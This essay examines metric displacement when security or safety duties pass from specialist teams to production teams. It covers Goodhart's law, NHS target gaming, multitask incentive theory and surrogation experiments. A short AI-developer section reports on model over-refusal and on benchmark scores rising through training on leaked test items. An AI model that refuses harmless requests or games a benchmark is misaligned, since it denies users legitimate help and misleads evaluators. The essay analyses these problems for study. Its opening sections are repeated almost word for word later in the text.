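# Metric displacement when safety or security duties pass to production teams

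## What moves to production teams and what metric displacement means

Metric displacement occurs when a number that used to stand for a goal replaces it. For example, a hospital that wants to treat its patients promptly starts to count waiting times. Some years later, its managers focus on improving and reporting the waiting times, and may even believe in them, regardless of what has happened to the patients. The same can happen when a company reorganises its safety, security or quality work. According to DORA, a research programme on software delivery at Google Cloud, security testing in traditional software development came after the programmers had finished. Many companies now ask programmers to do much of that work themselves, and managers who cannot see how programmers exercise judgement are tempted to assess the work by counting tickets closed and scans passed.

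A production team builds and ships the product. At an AI developer, this is the team that trains the released model. A specialist team works mainly on safety, security or quality and does not ship the product. An absorbed duty is work that specialists used to do and a production team now does. A proxy is something countable used in place of a goal that is hard to observe.

### The work that leaves no count

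Much of a security specialist's work is never recorded in any database. She decides which part of the product to examine most closely this month. She judges how bad a flaw is, which depends on who could reach it and what they would gain. She tells a product manager that a feature should not be built as planned, and if she persuades him, there is no flaw to log because the feature never introduces one.

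Other parts of her work can be counted: findings, tickets (entries in a task system that someone has to close), scans run and passed, and days from report to repair. Factories have a similar imbalance. Process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, has very few events to count in a normal year, while slips, falls and other personal injuries happen regularly. We have no general reason to think the countable part of such a job is the valuable part.

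A hypothetical web application has a common kind of security flaw. The application lets customers download their invoices, and each invoice's web address ends in a number. The server checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them, so anyone with an account can read other people's invoices by changing the number.

In a company with a specialist team, a reviewer finds this flaw because she has seen similar pages go wrong and distrusts this one. She tests the page and confirms the flaw. She guesses that the delivery notes have the same flaw because they come from the same template, and they do. She rates it as severe because invoices carry home addresses. After the programmers repair it, she tries to break the repair, then asks why the template allowed the mistake. The final count is two findings, both closed.

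Suppose the application now belongs to a production team that has absorbed the duty. A scanner, a program that searches code for known patterns of error, runs on every change. Here a number first replaces a judgement, because the scanner's rules determine where to look and the team takes "zero alarms" to mean that the page is safe. Scanners have particular trouble detecting this flaw, since the code may never state which customer owns which invoice. If an alarm does go off, the tool assigns a severity score from a fixed table, and nobody thinks about home addresses. The alarm becomes a ticket and joins a queue. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), an engineering post about repairing faults in new code, reports that one engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting and that noisy, minor signals can obscure an important one. The team now decides what to fix first by score and due date. A programmer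 adds the missing check to the invoice page, and the ticket closes when the scanner no longer raises the alarm, without anyone trying to break the repair. At the end of the month, a manager reads that the team closed nearly all its security tickets on time and uses that percentage in place of a judgement about whether customers' data are safe, although the delivery notes still have the flaw.

When this becomes routine, the result is checkbox compliance, in which required steps are recorded as done but don't serve their purpose. This can also happen in a specialist team. Its head tracks metrics too, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of findings will find many minor problems. But in a specialist team, the work that isn't counted is at least part of somebody's main job.

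### Why companies embed the work anyway

The invoice example is somewhat unfair to production teams because it starts after somebody has already written the page, and the best argument for embedding concerns what happens earlier. Flaws found after development are expensive to fix, especially architectural ones, as DORA argues, and it is hard to predict how long the repair will take. A programmer who thinks about invoice ownership while designing the page only has to change a line in the design. Automated tests also run on every change, at a scale that manual review cannot match. The idea is an old one in manufacturing, where the quality theorist W. Edwards Deming told managers to "cease dependence on inspection" and build quality into the product from the start.

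There is some evidence of faster repair. DORA cites its 2016 State of DevOps research, in which high-performing software teams spent 50 percent less time remediating security issues than low-performing ones. The two groups presumably differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that embedding security work in the teams caused the difference. Remediation time is also a proxy, since it falls whether a team makes fewer mistakes or just notices fewer of them.

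DORA also recommends keeping the specialists when the work is embedded. They join the design phase of every project, approve the libraries that programmers use and contribute to the automated tests. DORA calls failure to collaborate with them the biggest mistake a team can make. Its evidence therefore does not support handing over the duty and dissolving the specialist team.

DORA suggests tracking the share of features that undergo an early security review, which should rise, and the time that reviews add to development, which should fall to an agreed minimum. A company can achieve both by learning to review well, but also by reviewing everything superficially.

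### Gaming, drifting effort and surrogation

Displacement takes three forms, which differ in what the people involved know and intend. England's National Health Service (NHS) provides examples of two of them. From 2001, NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, received published ratings of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on a few key targets. Chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs.

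Gaming is knowingly raising the proxy without serving the goal. One NHS target required that every patient be able to see a general practitioner within two working days, and many practices met it by refusing to book anyone further ahead than that. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, cite a survey in which 30 percent of patients reported that they could not book three or more working days in advance. Similarly, a programmer might knowingly mark a genuine alarm as false to clear the queue. The figures would suggest progress, but someone who compared a sample of closed tickets with the code would find entries that did not match it.

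Effort can also move towards what managers count without anyone falsifying a record. Eye clinics in Bristol met a waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood, in *What's measured is what matters* (2006), report an estimate that at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. They call this shift in effort an output distortion and treat it as a kind of gaming. The two are arguably distinct, since a manager may move staff openly and in good faith, believing that the target reflects what the government wants most. According to National Health Executive, a report by the health-data company Dr Foster made roughly this distinction, separating "tunnel vision" from wilful manipulation of data. The economists Holmström and Milgrom formally modelled the general problem in 1991. An observer sees figures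 that are true and improving, while the loss shows only where nobody keeps figures, for instance in design discussions that no longer take place.

*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) describes surrogation as managers losing sight of what a measure represents and acting as though the measure were the goal itself. They do this sincerely. A surrogating engineer who is asked whether the product is secure honestly answers with the scan pass rate, and does not think about what the scanner misses, even when he has time to find out. Bonuses make surrogation worse, but the experiment in *Surrogation* found that the presence of a measure was enough to cause it, even with no pay attached. Surrogation can therefore affect people whom Bevan and Hood would call "honest triers", who share the organisation's goals and would never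 manipulate the data.

The headline figure doesn't show any of this. Bevan and Hood argue that when reported performance meets a target, neither government nor the public can tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured work suffered as a result, whether people met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or whether somebody manipulated or invented the data.

This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Once people know that others will use a figure to control them, they behave differently, and the figure becomes less useful because it tracks the goal less closely.

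*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) finds mathematically that the effect of optimizing a metric depends on how the gap between the metric and the goal behaves. The paper constructs a case in which pushing too hard on the metric does damage when that gap has a heavy tail, meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare. A company can't assume that it is in this bad case just because it has a target.

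### Rival explanations, and what a study needs

A product can become less safe after a transfer for reasons unrelated to measurement. The production team may have too few people. DORA cites one security engineer's estimate that large companies have one security person for every ten infrastructure people and every hundred developers. At that ratio, a great deal will go unexamined whichever metrics the company uses. The production team may also have less security skill than the team that did the work before, since many developers do not know even the common risks on the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web security flaws. Or the company may have cut the budget at the same time, perhaps because the reorganisation was meant to save money.

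These causes have somewhat different effects. I expect a shortage of people or money to hurt both counted and uncounted work, so that the backlog grows and tickets close late. Under displacement, counted work should hold up or improve while uncounted work shrinks.

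## What moves to production teams and what metric displacement means

Metric displacement happens when a number replaces the goal it used to represent. For example, a hospital that wants to treat its patients promptly starts to count waiting times. Some years later, its managers work to improve the waiting times, report them and may even believe in them, regardless of what has happened to the patients. The same can happen when a company reorganises its safety, security or quality work. According to DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, security testing in traditional software development came after the programmers had finished. Many companies now ask programmers to do much of that work themselves, and managers who cannot observe the programmers' judgement are tempted to assess the work by tickets closed and scans passed.

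A production team builds and ships the product. At an AI developer, this is the team that trains the released model. A specialist team works mainly on safety, security or quality and does not ship the product. An absorbed duty is work that specialists used to do and a production team now does. A proxy is something countable that stands in for a goal that is hard to observe.

### The work that leaves no count

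Much of a security specialist's work is never recorded in a database. She decides which part of the product to examine this month. She judges how bad a flaw is by who could reach it and what they would gain. She also tells a product manager that a feature should not be built as planned, and if she persuades him, there is no flaw to log.

Other parts of her work can be counted, including findings, tickets (entries in a task system that someone has to close), scans run and passed, and days from report to repair. Factories have a similar imbalance. Process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, has very few events to count in a normal year, while slips, falls and other personal injuries happen more regularly. We have no general reason to think that the countable part of such a job is the valuable part.

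In an invented example of an ordinary flaw, a web application lets customers download their invoices, and the address of each invoice ends in a number. The server checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them, so anyone with an account can read other people's invoices by changing the number.

In a company with a specialist team, a reviewer finds this flaw because she has seen similar pages go wrong and distrusts this one. She tries to exploit it and succeeds. She guesses correctly that the delivery notes, which use the same template, have the same flaw. She rates it as severe because invoices contain home addresses. After the programmers repair it, she tries to break the repair, then asks why the template allowed the mistake. The final count records two findings, both closed.

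When a production team absorbs the duty for this application, it runs a scanner, a program that searches code for known patterns of error, on every change. A number has already replaced a judgement, because the scanner's rules determine where the team looks and the team takes "zero alarms" to mean that the page is safe. Scanners have particular trouble with this flaw, since the code may never state which customer owns which invoice. If the scanner does raise an alarm, it assigns a severity score from a fixed table, and nobody considers the home addresses at risk. The alarm becomes a ticket in a queue, which the team works through by score and due date. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), an engineering post about repairing faults in new code, reports that one engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting and that noisy, minor signals can drown out an important one. Once a programmer adds the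 missing check to the invoice page, the team relies on a passed scan to close the ticket instead of trying to break the repair. At the end of the month, a manager reads that the team closed nearly all its security tickets on time and uses that percentage in place of a judgement about whether customers' data are safe, even though the delivery notes still have the flaw.

When this becomes routine, the company has checkbox compliance, in which required steps are recorded as done without serving their purpose. The same can happen in a specialist team. Its head also has a dashboard, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of findings will find many minor problems. But the uncounted work there is at least part of somebody's main job.

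### Why companies embed the work anyway

The invoice example understates the case for production teams because it starts after somebody has written the page, and the best argument for embedding concerns what happens earlier. Flaws found after development are expensive to fix, as DORA argues, especially architectural ones, and it is hard to predict how long the repair will take. A programmer who thinks about invoice ownership while designing the page only has to change a line in the design. Automated tests also run on every change, at a scale that manual review cannot match. The idea is an old one in manufacturing, where the quality theorist W. Edwards Deming told managers to "cease dependence on inspection" and build quality into the product from the start.

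There is some evidence of faster repair. In the 2016 State of DevOps Report, which DORA cites, high-performing software teams spent 50 percent less time remediating security issues than low-performing ones. These teams presumably differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that embedding caused the difference. Remediation time is also a proxy, since it falls both when a team makes fewer mistakes and when it notices fewer of them.

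The recommendation is to embed the work while keeping the specialists, who join the design phase of every project, help choose the libraries that programmers use and contribute to the automated tests. DORA calls failure to collaborate with them the biggest mistake. A company that hands over the duty and dissolves the specialist team therefore cannot cite this evidence to support that decision.

DORA suggests tracking the share of features that get an early security review, which should rise, and the time that reviews take, which should fall to an agreed minimum. A company can achieve both by learning to review well or by reviewing everything superficially.

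### Gaming, drifting effort and surrogation

Displacement takes three forms, which differ in what the people involved know and intend. Some of the clearest examples come from England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2001, NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, received a published rating of zero to three stars that depended heavily on a few key targets. The chief executive of a trust with no stars risked losing their job.

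Gaming is knowingly raising the proxy without serving the goal. One NHS target required general practices to offer every patient an appointment within two working days, and many practices met it by refusing to book any further ahead. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, cite a survey in which 30 percent of patients said they could not book three or more working days in advance. The software equivalent is a programmer who knowingly marks a genuine alarm as false to clear the queue. Someone who sees only the figures will think the team is making progress, but comparing a sample of closed tickets with the code will reveal entries that do not match it.

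Staff can also shift effort towards what managers count without falsifying any records. Eye clinics in Bristol met a waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood (2006) report an estimate that at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. In *What's measured is what matters*, they call this an output distortion and class it as gaming. Output distortion is arguably separate from gaming, since a manager may shift staff openly and in good faith, believing that the target expresses what the government wants most. According to National Health Executive, a report by Dr Foster, a publisher of hospital data, made roughly the same distinction, between "tunnel vision" and wilful manipulation of data. The economists Holmström and Milgrom modelled the general problem formally in 1991. An observer sees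 accurate, improving figures, while the loss appears only in work that nobody measures, such as design discussions that no longer take place.

Surrogation occurs when people lose sight of the goal a measure represents and sincerely treat the measure as the goal, as Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) describe managers doing in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*. A surrogating engineer who is asked whether the product is secure honestly answers with the scan pass rate, and does not think to ask what the scanner misses even when he has time to find out. Bonuses make this worse, but the experiment in *Surrogation* found that the presence of a measure was enough, even with no pay attached to it. Surrogation could therefore affect even the people whom Bevan and Hood call "honest triers", who broadly share the organisation's goals and do not fiddle the data.

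Bevan and Hood argue that when reported performance meets a target, neither government nor the public can tell from the headline figure whether all is well, whether unmeasured work has suffered to achieve it, whether people have met the target without serving its purpose, or whether somebody has manipulated or invented the data.

People usually call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Once people know that others will use a figure to control them, they change their behavior. This weakens the link between the figure and the goal, which is what made the figure useful.

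How much a metric's link to its goal weakens depends on how the gap between them behaves, according to the mathematical analysis in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). The paper constructs a case in which optimisation of the metric goes too far when that gap has a heavy tail, meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare. The existence of a target therefore does not prove that the goal has suffered.

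### Rival explanations, and what a study needs

A product can become less safe after a transfer for reasons unrelated to measurement. The production team may have too few people. DORA cites one security engineer's estimate that large companies have one security person for every ten infrastructure people and every hundred developers. At that ratio, much will go unexamined whatever metrics the company uses. The production team may also have less security skill than the team it took over from, since many developers do not know even the common risks on the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web security flaws. Or the company may have cut the budget at the same time, perhaps because it reorganised to save money.

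These causes should have somewhat different effects. When people or money run short, counted and uncounted work both suffer, so the backlog grows and tickets close late. A team that lacks the skill fails even when nobody is counting, and its members do not see the problem when shown the invoice page. Under displacement, the counted work should hold up or improve while the uncounted work shrinks. These patterns can be hard to tell apart, because an overworked team may well keep doing the work its manager can see and drop the rest. In that case, shortage and displacement are both to blame.

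A convincing study therefore needs a record of conditions before the transfer, to show whether anything got worse. It also needs to establish what managers counted, from what date, and what depended on the count. Finally, it needs an outcome recorded independently of that measure, such as break-ins, injuries or an outsider's test, because a team that has displaced its goal will look fine by its own numbers. A comparison group that kept the old arrangement helps a great deal in ruling out staffing and budget changes as the cause, provided that these changes were the same in both groups.

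In English NHS accident and emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent under a target by the spring of 2004. Among 17 ambulance trusts with comparable data, the number that reached three quarters of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes rose from one in the year to March 2000 to 14 five years later. Wales had the same ambulance target without the star ratings, and its response rate stayed at about half. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody would want to return to the performance of the years before targets, and these figures make that hard to dispute. The Bristol cases show an outcome that the waiting-time figures could not. However, they come from one city's eye services, and the effect of the ratings on unmeasured care across England remained unclear. The star ratings also did not move a duty from specialists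 to anyone else, so they are a model for the method but only indirect evidence about transfers.

### The same questions at an AI developer

AI developers divide comparable work among teams, and the division changes over time. OpenAI, for example, has reorganised its alignment staff more than once. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Much alignment work takes place in post-training, which uses examples and rewards to shape a model's behaviour after it has learned patterns from a very large body of data. The people who do this work are a production team because they make the model that the company releases. Developers usually publish their test results and known risks in a report called a system card.

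A model's refusal rate is the share of a set of prompts that it declines to answer. A high rate is good when the prompts request help with a crime, but on harmless prompts it is a fault that researchers call over-refusal, in which the model declines a question because it resembles a dangerous one. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests for language models, gives the example of "how to kill a Python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the dangerous prompts, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used.

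It is also easy to change. In *XSTest* (2023), an early test of over-refusal, a Mistral model fully refused 0.8 percent of 250 harmless prompts without a protective instruction and 9.6 percent with one. The model is long out of date, but the example shows how much a single instruction can change the refusal rate.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of such prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 categories of hazard and grades a system mostly by comparing it with a reference system. A "Good" system gives between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as the reference. If the prompts get into a model's training data, its score rises without the model becoming safer. The remedy is a held-out test, where the people who train the model have never had access to the items or scoring. AILuminate has 12,000 public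 practice prompts per language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. MLCommons adopted this mixture "to prevent gaming".

Keeping the test secret protects the score against training on the answers, but it doesn't address hazards the test omits. AILuminate's general safety test grades single replies to single prompts, so it leaves out harms that develop over a longer conversation. A team could honestly earn the top grade without having looked for those harms.

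## What incentive theory predicts when a duty changes hands

Economists treat this as a problem between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it and whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. In older models the agent has a single task, and the main drawback of strong incentives is that they make his income depend on luck. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent with several tasks. His pay then also affects how he divides his attention among them, and sometimes draws it away from the task that matters most.

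### One agent and several tasks

Suppose a teacher's pay depends on his pupils' scores in tests of basic skills. Critics of such schemes expect him to teach those skills at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't measure.

In the model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task. His effort has a cost to him and a value to the principal, who sees a noisy signal of it on some tasks and no signal on others. She pays him a fixed wage plus a rate for each signal, and he adds effort to each task until the extra pay no longer covers the extra cost to him.

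The tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, as when both draw on the same limited time and energy. Paying more for test scores then draws effort away from everything else. The principal cannot offset this by paying for curiosity, because she cannot measure it. If she relies on pay alone, she can protect the unmeasured task only by paying less for the measured one.

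With one measured and one unmeasured task, and some effort going to each, the best rate for the measured task is, in simplified notation:

b = (V₁ − kV₂) / (1 + rσ²h)

V₁ and V₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the principal, and k is the effort lost from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. In the denominator, r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the signal, and h is how much the bonus rate must rise to draw out one more unit of effort. The denominator reflects the older theory, in which incentives should be weaker when the signal is noisier or the agent is more cautious. The numerator adds the effect of competition between tasks. If each extra hour of measured work takes half an hour from unmeasured work that is worth twice as much, the numerator is zero and so is the best bonus, even if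 the measure is perfectly accurate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which the agent finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever task he spends it on. If he then earns any extra pay for the measured task, he puts all his effort into it. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and such a clause would be easy to write. A builder offered that bonus would stop attending to detail. If the job is worthless without such attention, a fixed price is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The argument assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, and will divide it as the client asks.

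A production team is usually already rewarded strongly for output, since its managers can see whether it ships. When the team takes on a security duty, the model predicts that it will spend time on the next feature instead of the unmeasured parts of that duty, such as questioning a design. If a manager notices and sets a target for closed tickets, the team may make time for the security work that can be counted, but it will still have too little incentive to question designs.

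The specialist team had protected that work by keeping it in a separate job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer who can divide tasks freely between two workers should give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to the other, with weaker incentives, even if the workers are identical. Transferring the duty to a production team puts both kinds of task in the same job.

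But the formula describes the best contract, and a company that followed it would weaken the rewards for shipping on the day it moved the duty. Predicting displacement therefore requires assuming that the company leaves those rewards roughly as they were. It also requires assuming that the tasks are substitutes. A programmer who already has a design in her head may need little extra effort to check it for flaws, in which case k is negative and rewards for building features also encourage some security work. This is DORA's argument for embedding, in the model's terms. The argument is probably right about some security work and wrong about the rest, but the theory doesn't determine the proportions.

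### Ten hours of security work

Suppose the team has reserved ten hours for security work, so shipping no longer competes for that time. Fixing a routine finding, such as an outdated library, takes half an hour and removes one unit of expected loss. Fixing a design flaw, such as a template that never checks who owns an invoice, takes five hours and removes 30 units.

| Use of the ten hours | Tickets closed | Expected loss removed |
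|---|---|---|
| All routine findings | 20 | 20 |
| Five hours on each | 11 | 40 |
| All design flaws | 2 | 60 |

A team whose manager counts tickets will choose the work in the first row. Every ticket is genuine, but the company forgoes 40 units of protection. Even if only half of the five-hour design reviews found a flaw, ten hours of them would still remove 30 units on average. Design work removes more than ticket work as long as more than one review in three finds a flaw.

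The obvious fix is to weight tickets by severity. If a routine ticket earns one point, each design ticket must earn more than ten for two of them to outscore twenty routine ones. A scale from one to five wouldn't change the team's choice, but any weight above ten would, so the company doesn't need to know that the true figure is 30.

A severity score needs somebody to assign the weights. If the team rates its own tickets, it can call each routine finding a four and collect 80 points in ten hours, compared with 60 for honestly rated work on design flaws. A scanner's fixed table prevents this, but the scanner misses many design flaws and so cannot rate them. A specialist could rate both kinds properly by asking who could reach the flaw and what they would gain. That was the skilled part of the old job, so making a severity score work means returning some of the duty to a specialist.

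The ticket count was exact, so noise does not explain what went wrong with it. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two separate properties, risk and distortion. Distortion concerns how closely the measure and the goal move together when the agent changes what he does. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, present a compact version in which one pair of numbers gives the effects of two kinds of effort on the goal and a second pair gives their effects on the measure. If the pairs are drawn as arrows, the best bonus rate is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the measure rewards both kinds of work in the right proportion and 0 when raising the measure does nothing for the goal.

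In the example, an hour of routine work adds 2 to the goal and 2 to the ticket count, while an hour of design work adds 6 to the goal but only 0.2 to the ticket count. The cosine of the angle between the goal pair (2, 6) and the ticket pair (2, 0.2) is about 0.4. Under the textbook assumption that the cost of each kind of effort rises with its square, the best bonus can secure a share of the attainable net benefit equal to the squared cosine. That share is about a sixth for plain ticket counts, and it rises to 80 percent if each design flaw counts as ten tickets. Even a rough severity scale is therefore far better than none, if the ratings are honest.

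### Four ways for a measure to fail

A measure can lose its connection to a goal for reasons other than effort moving between tasks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart arises from selection alone. Suppose a company tests many suppliers' products for security and picks the one with the highest score, where each score is true quality plus measurement error. Let quality and error be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. A product that scores 4 then has an expected true quality of 2, because quality and error each account for half the score on average. The expected quality is the score multiplied by quality's share of the total variance. If error had three times the variance of quality, a score of 4 would imply an expected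 quality of 1.

When the company retests the winner, it should expect a 2, even though nobody in this example has cheated or reacted to the test. A manager who doesn't know this could easily mistake the drop for gaming. Choosing the winner was still worthwhile, because a 4 predicts better quality than a 3 on the same test.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. The discount can change a decision, since a 4 on the noisier test, discounted to 1, is a worse choice than a 3 on the better test, discounted to 1.5. But it cannot supply information the test didn't collect, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard some gap as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

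The halving depends on the normal distribution, under which a higher score always predicts higher quality. When very large gaps between measure and goal are common enough, raising the measure further can stop helping the goal or can harm it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the first case the weak form of the law and the second the strong form.

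In extremal Goodhart, a measure that tracks the goal across its ordinary range stops tracking it at the extreme values that selection favors. A company might have 1,000 software projects, ten of them in a programming language that its scanner cannot read. For nearly all the others, fewer alarms mean safer code, and one is so clean that it raises none. A manager who looks for the best teams by picking projects with zero alarms gets the clean project and the ten that the scanner could not read.

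Causal Goodhart occurs when a manager's intervention breaks the correlation between a measure and the goal it stands for. Experienced teams may both close tickets quickly and write safe code, so fast closing times and safety are correlated in last year's figures. If the company orders everyone to close tickets within a week, closing times fall, but nobody gains experience as a result. Safety stays the same, and closing times no longer indicate which teams are experienced.

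The adversarial variant involves someone with different aims. The best-known example is the possibly apocryphal story of colonial India, where the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A programmer who splits one finding into five tickets does much the same. Only this variant requires anyone to work against the company's purpose, so a security score that no longer tracks security is weak evidence of gaming.

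Manheim and Garrabrant expect all these effects to grow with the optimization power applied to the proxy, which is why they consider them especially important for AI. Researchers have since measured the effect in language models trained against a learned score. The incentive models above leave out surrogation because their agent never confuses the measure with the goal, so evidence for it has to come from experiments on people.

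### When the duty should survive the transfer

In the multitask model, incentives should be weak where important work is hard to measure, and some companies appear to follow this. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, whose franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. A manager with a large sales bonus would have reason to neglect the premises and the brand, which belong to the company. When a security duty passes to a production team, the relevant rewards are those for shipping. A team that gets no bonus for security tickets but is promoted for features still has a strong incentive to ship, and weakening it will probably reduce the company's output somewhat.

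A measure close to the goal removes the conflict at its source, as the severity weights did. The weights need not be in a formula. Gibbons and Kaplan describe arrangements in which a manager adjusts the weight given to a formal measure in light of things she and the team both saw, such as a difficult redesign that month. No court could verify such an adjustment, so the team has to trust her, and that trust depends on both sides expecting the relationship to continue. Gibbons and Kaplan also suggest, more speculatively, that people use measures better when they have helped to develop them, even if an outsider could have supplied better ones. Their support for this is thin and includes a speech by the head of Mobil's American marketing and refining business.

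Professional norms can protect unmeasured work too, since an engineer who would be ashamed to ship an unsafe design needs no bonus to check that a design is safe. An employer can give such people a narrow job of their own, which is roughly what a specialist team is. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) study the case where the work cannot be divided this way, and a manager who knows more than her employer about the consequences allocates a fixed resource between two goals. If one goal is much harder to measure, the employer does best to appoint a manager who cares about that goal more than he does.

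Suppose a company wants its team to spend 80 percent of its time on features and 20 percent on security, and its rewards for shipping push the feature share up by ten points. If the team lead would privately choose 70 percent, the rewards bring the share to 80. The company can keep its strong rewards for shipping and needs little or no security bonus. In this model, a larger bonus for security, the badly measured goal, would make matters worse by encouraging people to game the measure. The model also predicts that as measurement of a goal improves, for example through security dashboards, employers will choose managers who care less about that goal for its own sake.

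Independent audit makes hidden work visible. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories paying by the piece often monitor quality carefully, and argue that good quality would otherwise be expensive or impossible to maintain. They do not model an outside auditor, but the ten-hour example shows roughly how strict one would have to be. A team that spends five hours on a design flaw closes one ticket instead of ten. If auditors catch one neglected flaw in ten, the team must lose more than 90 tickets' worth of credit for each flaw caught before it gains by doing the design work. An occasional audit with mild penalties would change very little. Even a strict audit protects only what it covers, so piece-rate workers whose output passes inspection may still wear out the shared machines.

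### What a model cannot establish about a real company

The theory has a mixed record as a description of actual pay. Baker wrote in the *American Economic Review* that its ability to predict patterns of incentives "has not been very impressive". *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) describes the standard test as checking whether incentive pay is lower where conditions are more uncertain. Studies have often failed to find this. Their results are evidence mainly against the risk term in the formula's denominator. The movement of effort between tasks doesn't depend on that term, as the example of the builder who is indifferent to risk shows.

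Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their job-design model exaggerates an employer's freedom to group tasks, and that maintaining quality and producing output cannot always be separated. They cite studies of electronics firms, which found that companies tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. This finding fits the model but doesn't establish why firms chose employment, because the model allows two explanations. Employment may stop salespeople from neglecting customers' goodwill, or it may stop them from selling other firms' products on the side.

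The same difficulty arises with a company that praises security but pays only for shipping. A critic will call the praise window dressing, as one legal scholar called executives' weak environmental and social incentives at firms that professed such commitments. Chaigneau and Sahuguet show that the same pay scheme could be the best available if the company has chosen managers who care about the unrewarded goal. An investigator could not tell the two cases apart from the pay scheme alone, and would have to find out how the team spends its hours and what an outsider finds in the code.

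## Experiments on people who are given a measure

Accounting researchers have run experiments on surrogation, which the incentive models leave out. Economists have tested the models' prediction by paying factory workers for one part of their job. In a large trial in India, economists also changed who chose and paid the people who took the measurements.

### How surrogation arises

Surrogation shows up when the measure and the goal favour different options. Suppose a manager can pay for one of two projects. One would tidy old code and raise the scan pass rate from 94 to 99 percent. The other would redesign the login page, which would make customers much safer but leave the pass rate unchanged. If her bonus depends on the pass rate, she may choose the tidying to earn more, even though she knows the redesign is better. She is surrogating if she chooses the tidying because she thinks "more secure"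 means a higher pass rate.

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. The experiments drew on attribute substitution, the psychological theory that people who face a hard question, such as whether a product is secure, often answer an easier one without noticing. Participants surrogated more when their pay depended on one measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several measures of that goal. One plausible reason is that measures sometimes disagree. A manager who sees both a high pass rate and a bad result from an outside test has to ask which is more accurate.

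The experiment in *Surrogation* that produced surrogation without any pay also supports the explanation that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in brain scans. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active when people processed the names of measures than when they processed the names of strategic objectives. Greater brain activity and longer response times were correlated with less surrogation. This correlation doesn't prove that giving a busy manager more time would help, because people who answer slowly may simply be more careful.

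Two other experiments tested possible remedies. Choi and colleagues found in 2013 that managers surrogated less when they had selected the strategy themselves. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy did not reduce surrogation, although deliberation is a large part of selecting one. In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, Wang, Cheng and Chang (2023) tested flexible measurement systems in decisions about product innovation. Flexibility reduced surrogation when the business environment was more dynamic and when choosing one investment meant giving up another, so a company in a stable business has little reason to expect the same benefit.

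### A team that inherits its measure

None of these experiments involved people taking over a duty from someone else, so applying the results to production teams is an inference. The specialists who introduced a scan pass rate probably know what it leaves out, because they chose it for lack of a better measure. The production team chose neither the measure nor the security strategy behind it. It often has no other measure, and it has a release to finish. The experiments linked surrogation to being paid on a single measure, having no say in the strategy and putting in little mental effort, and all three could easily apply to such a team.

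The main weakness of this inference is that Choi and colleagues varied who chose the strategy, while the team has inherited a measure as well. People might even be more wary of a measure imposed on them. Programmers who resent the pass rate are unlikely to mistake it for security, though they may be quicker to game it.

If the inference is right, a company would do better to let the team decide which threats to defend against than to hold a workshop about a strategy that head office has already fixed. The evidence only partly supports Gibbons and Kaplan's suggestion that people use measures better when they have helped develop them, since taking part in the discussion was not enough. Adding a second measure should help too, but only if it can reveal problems that the first misses. The share of scanner tickets closed on time adds little to a scan pass rate, because both numbers come from the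 same scanner and so miss the same flaws.

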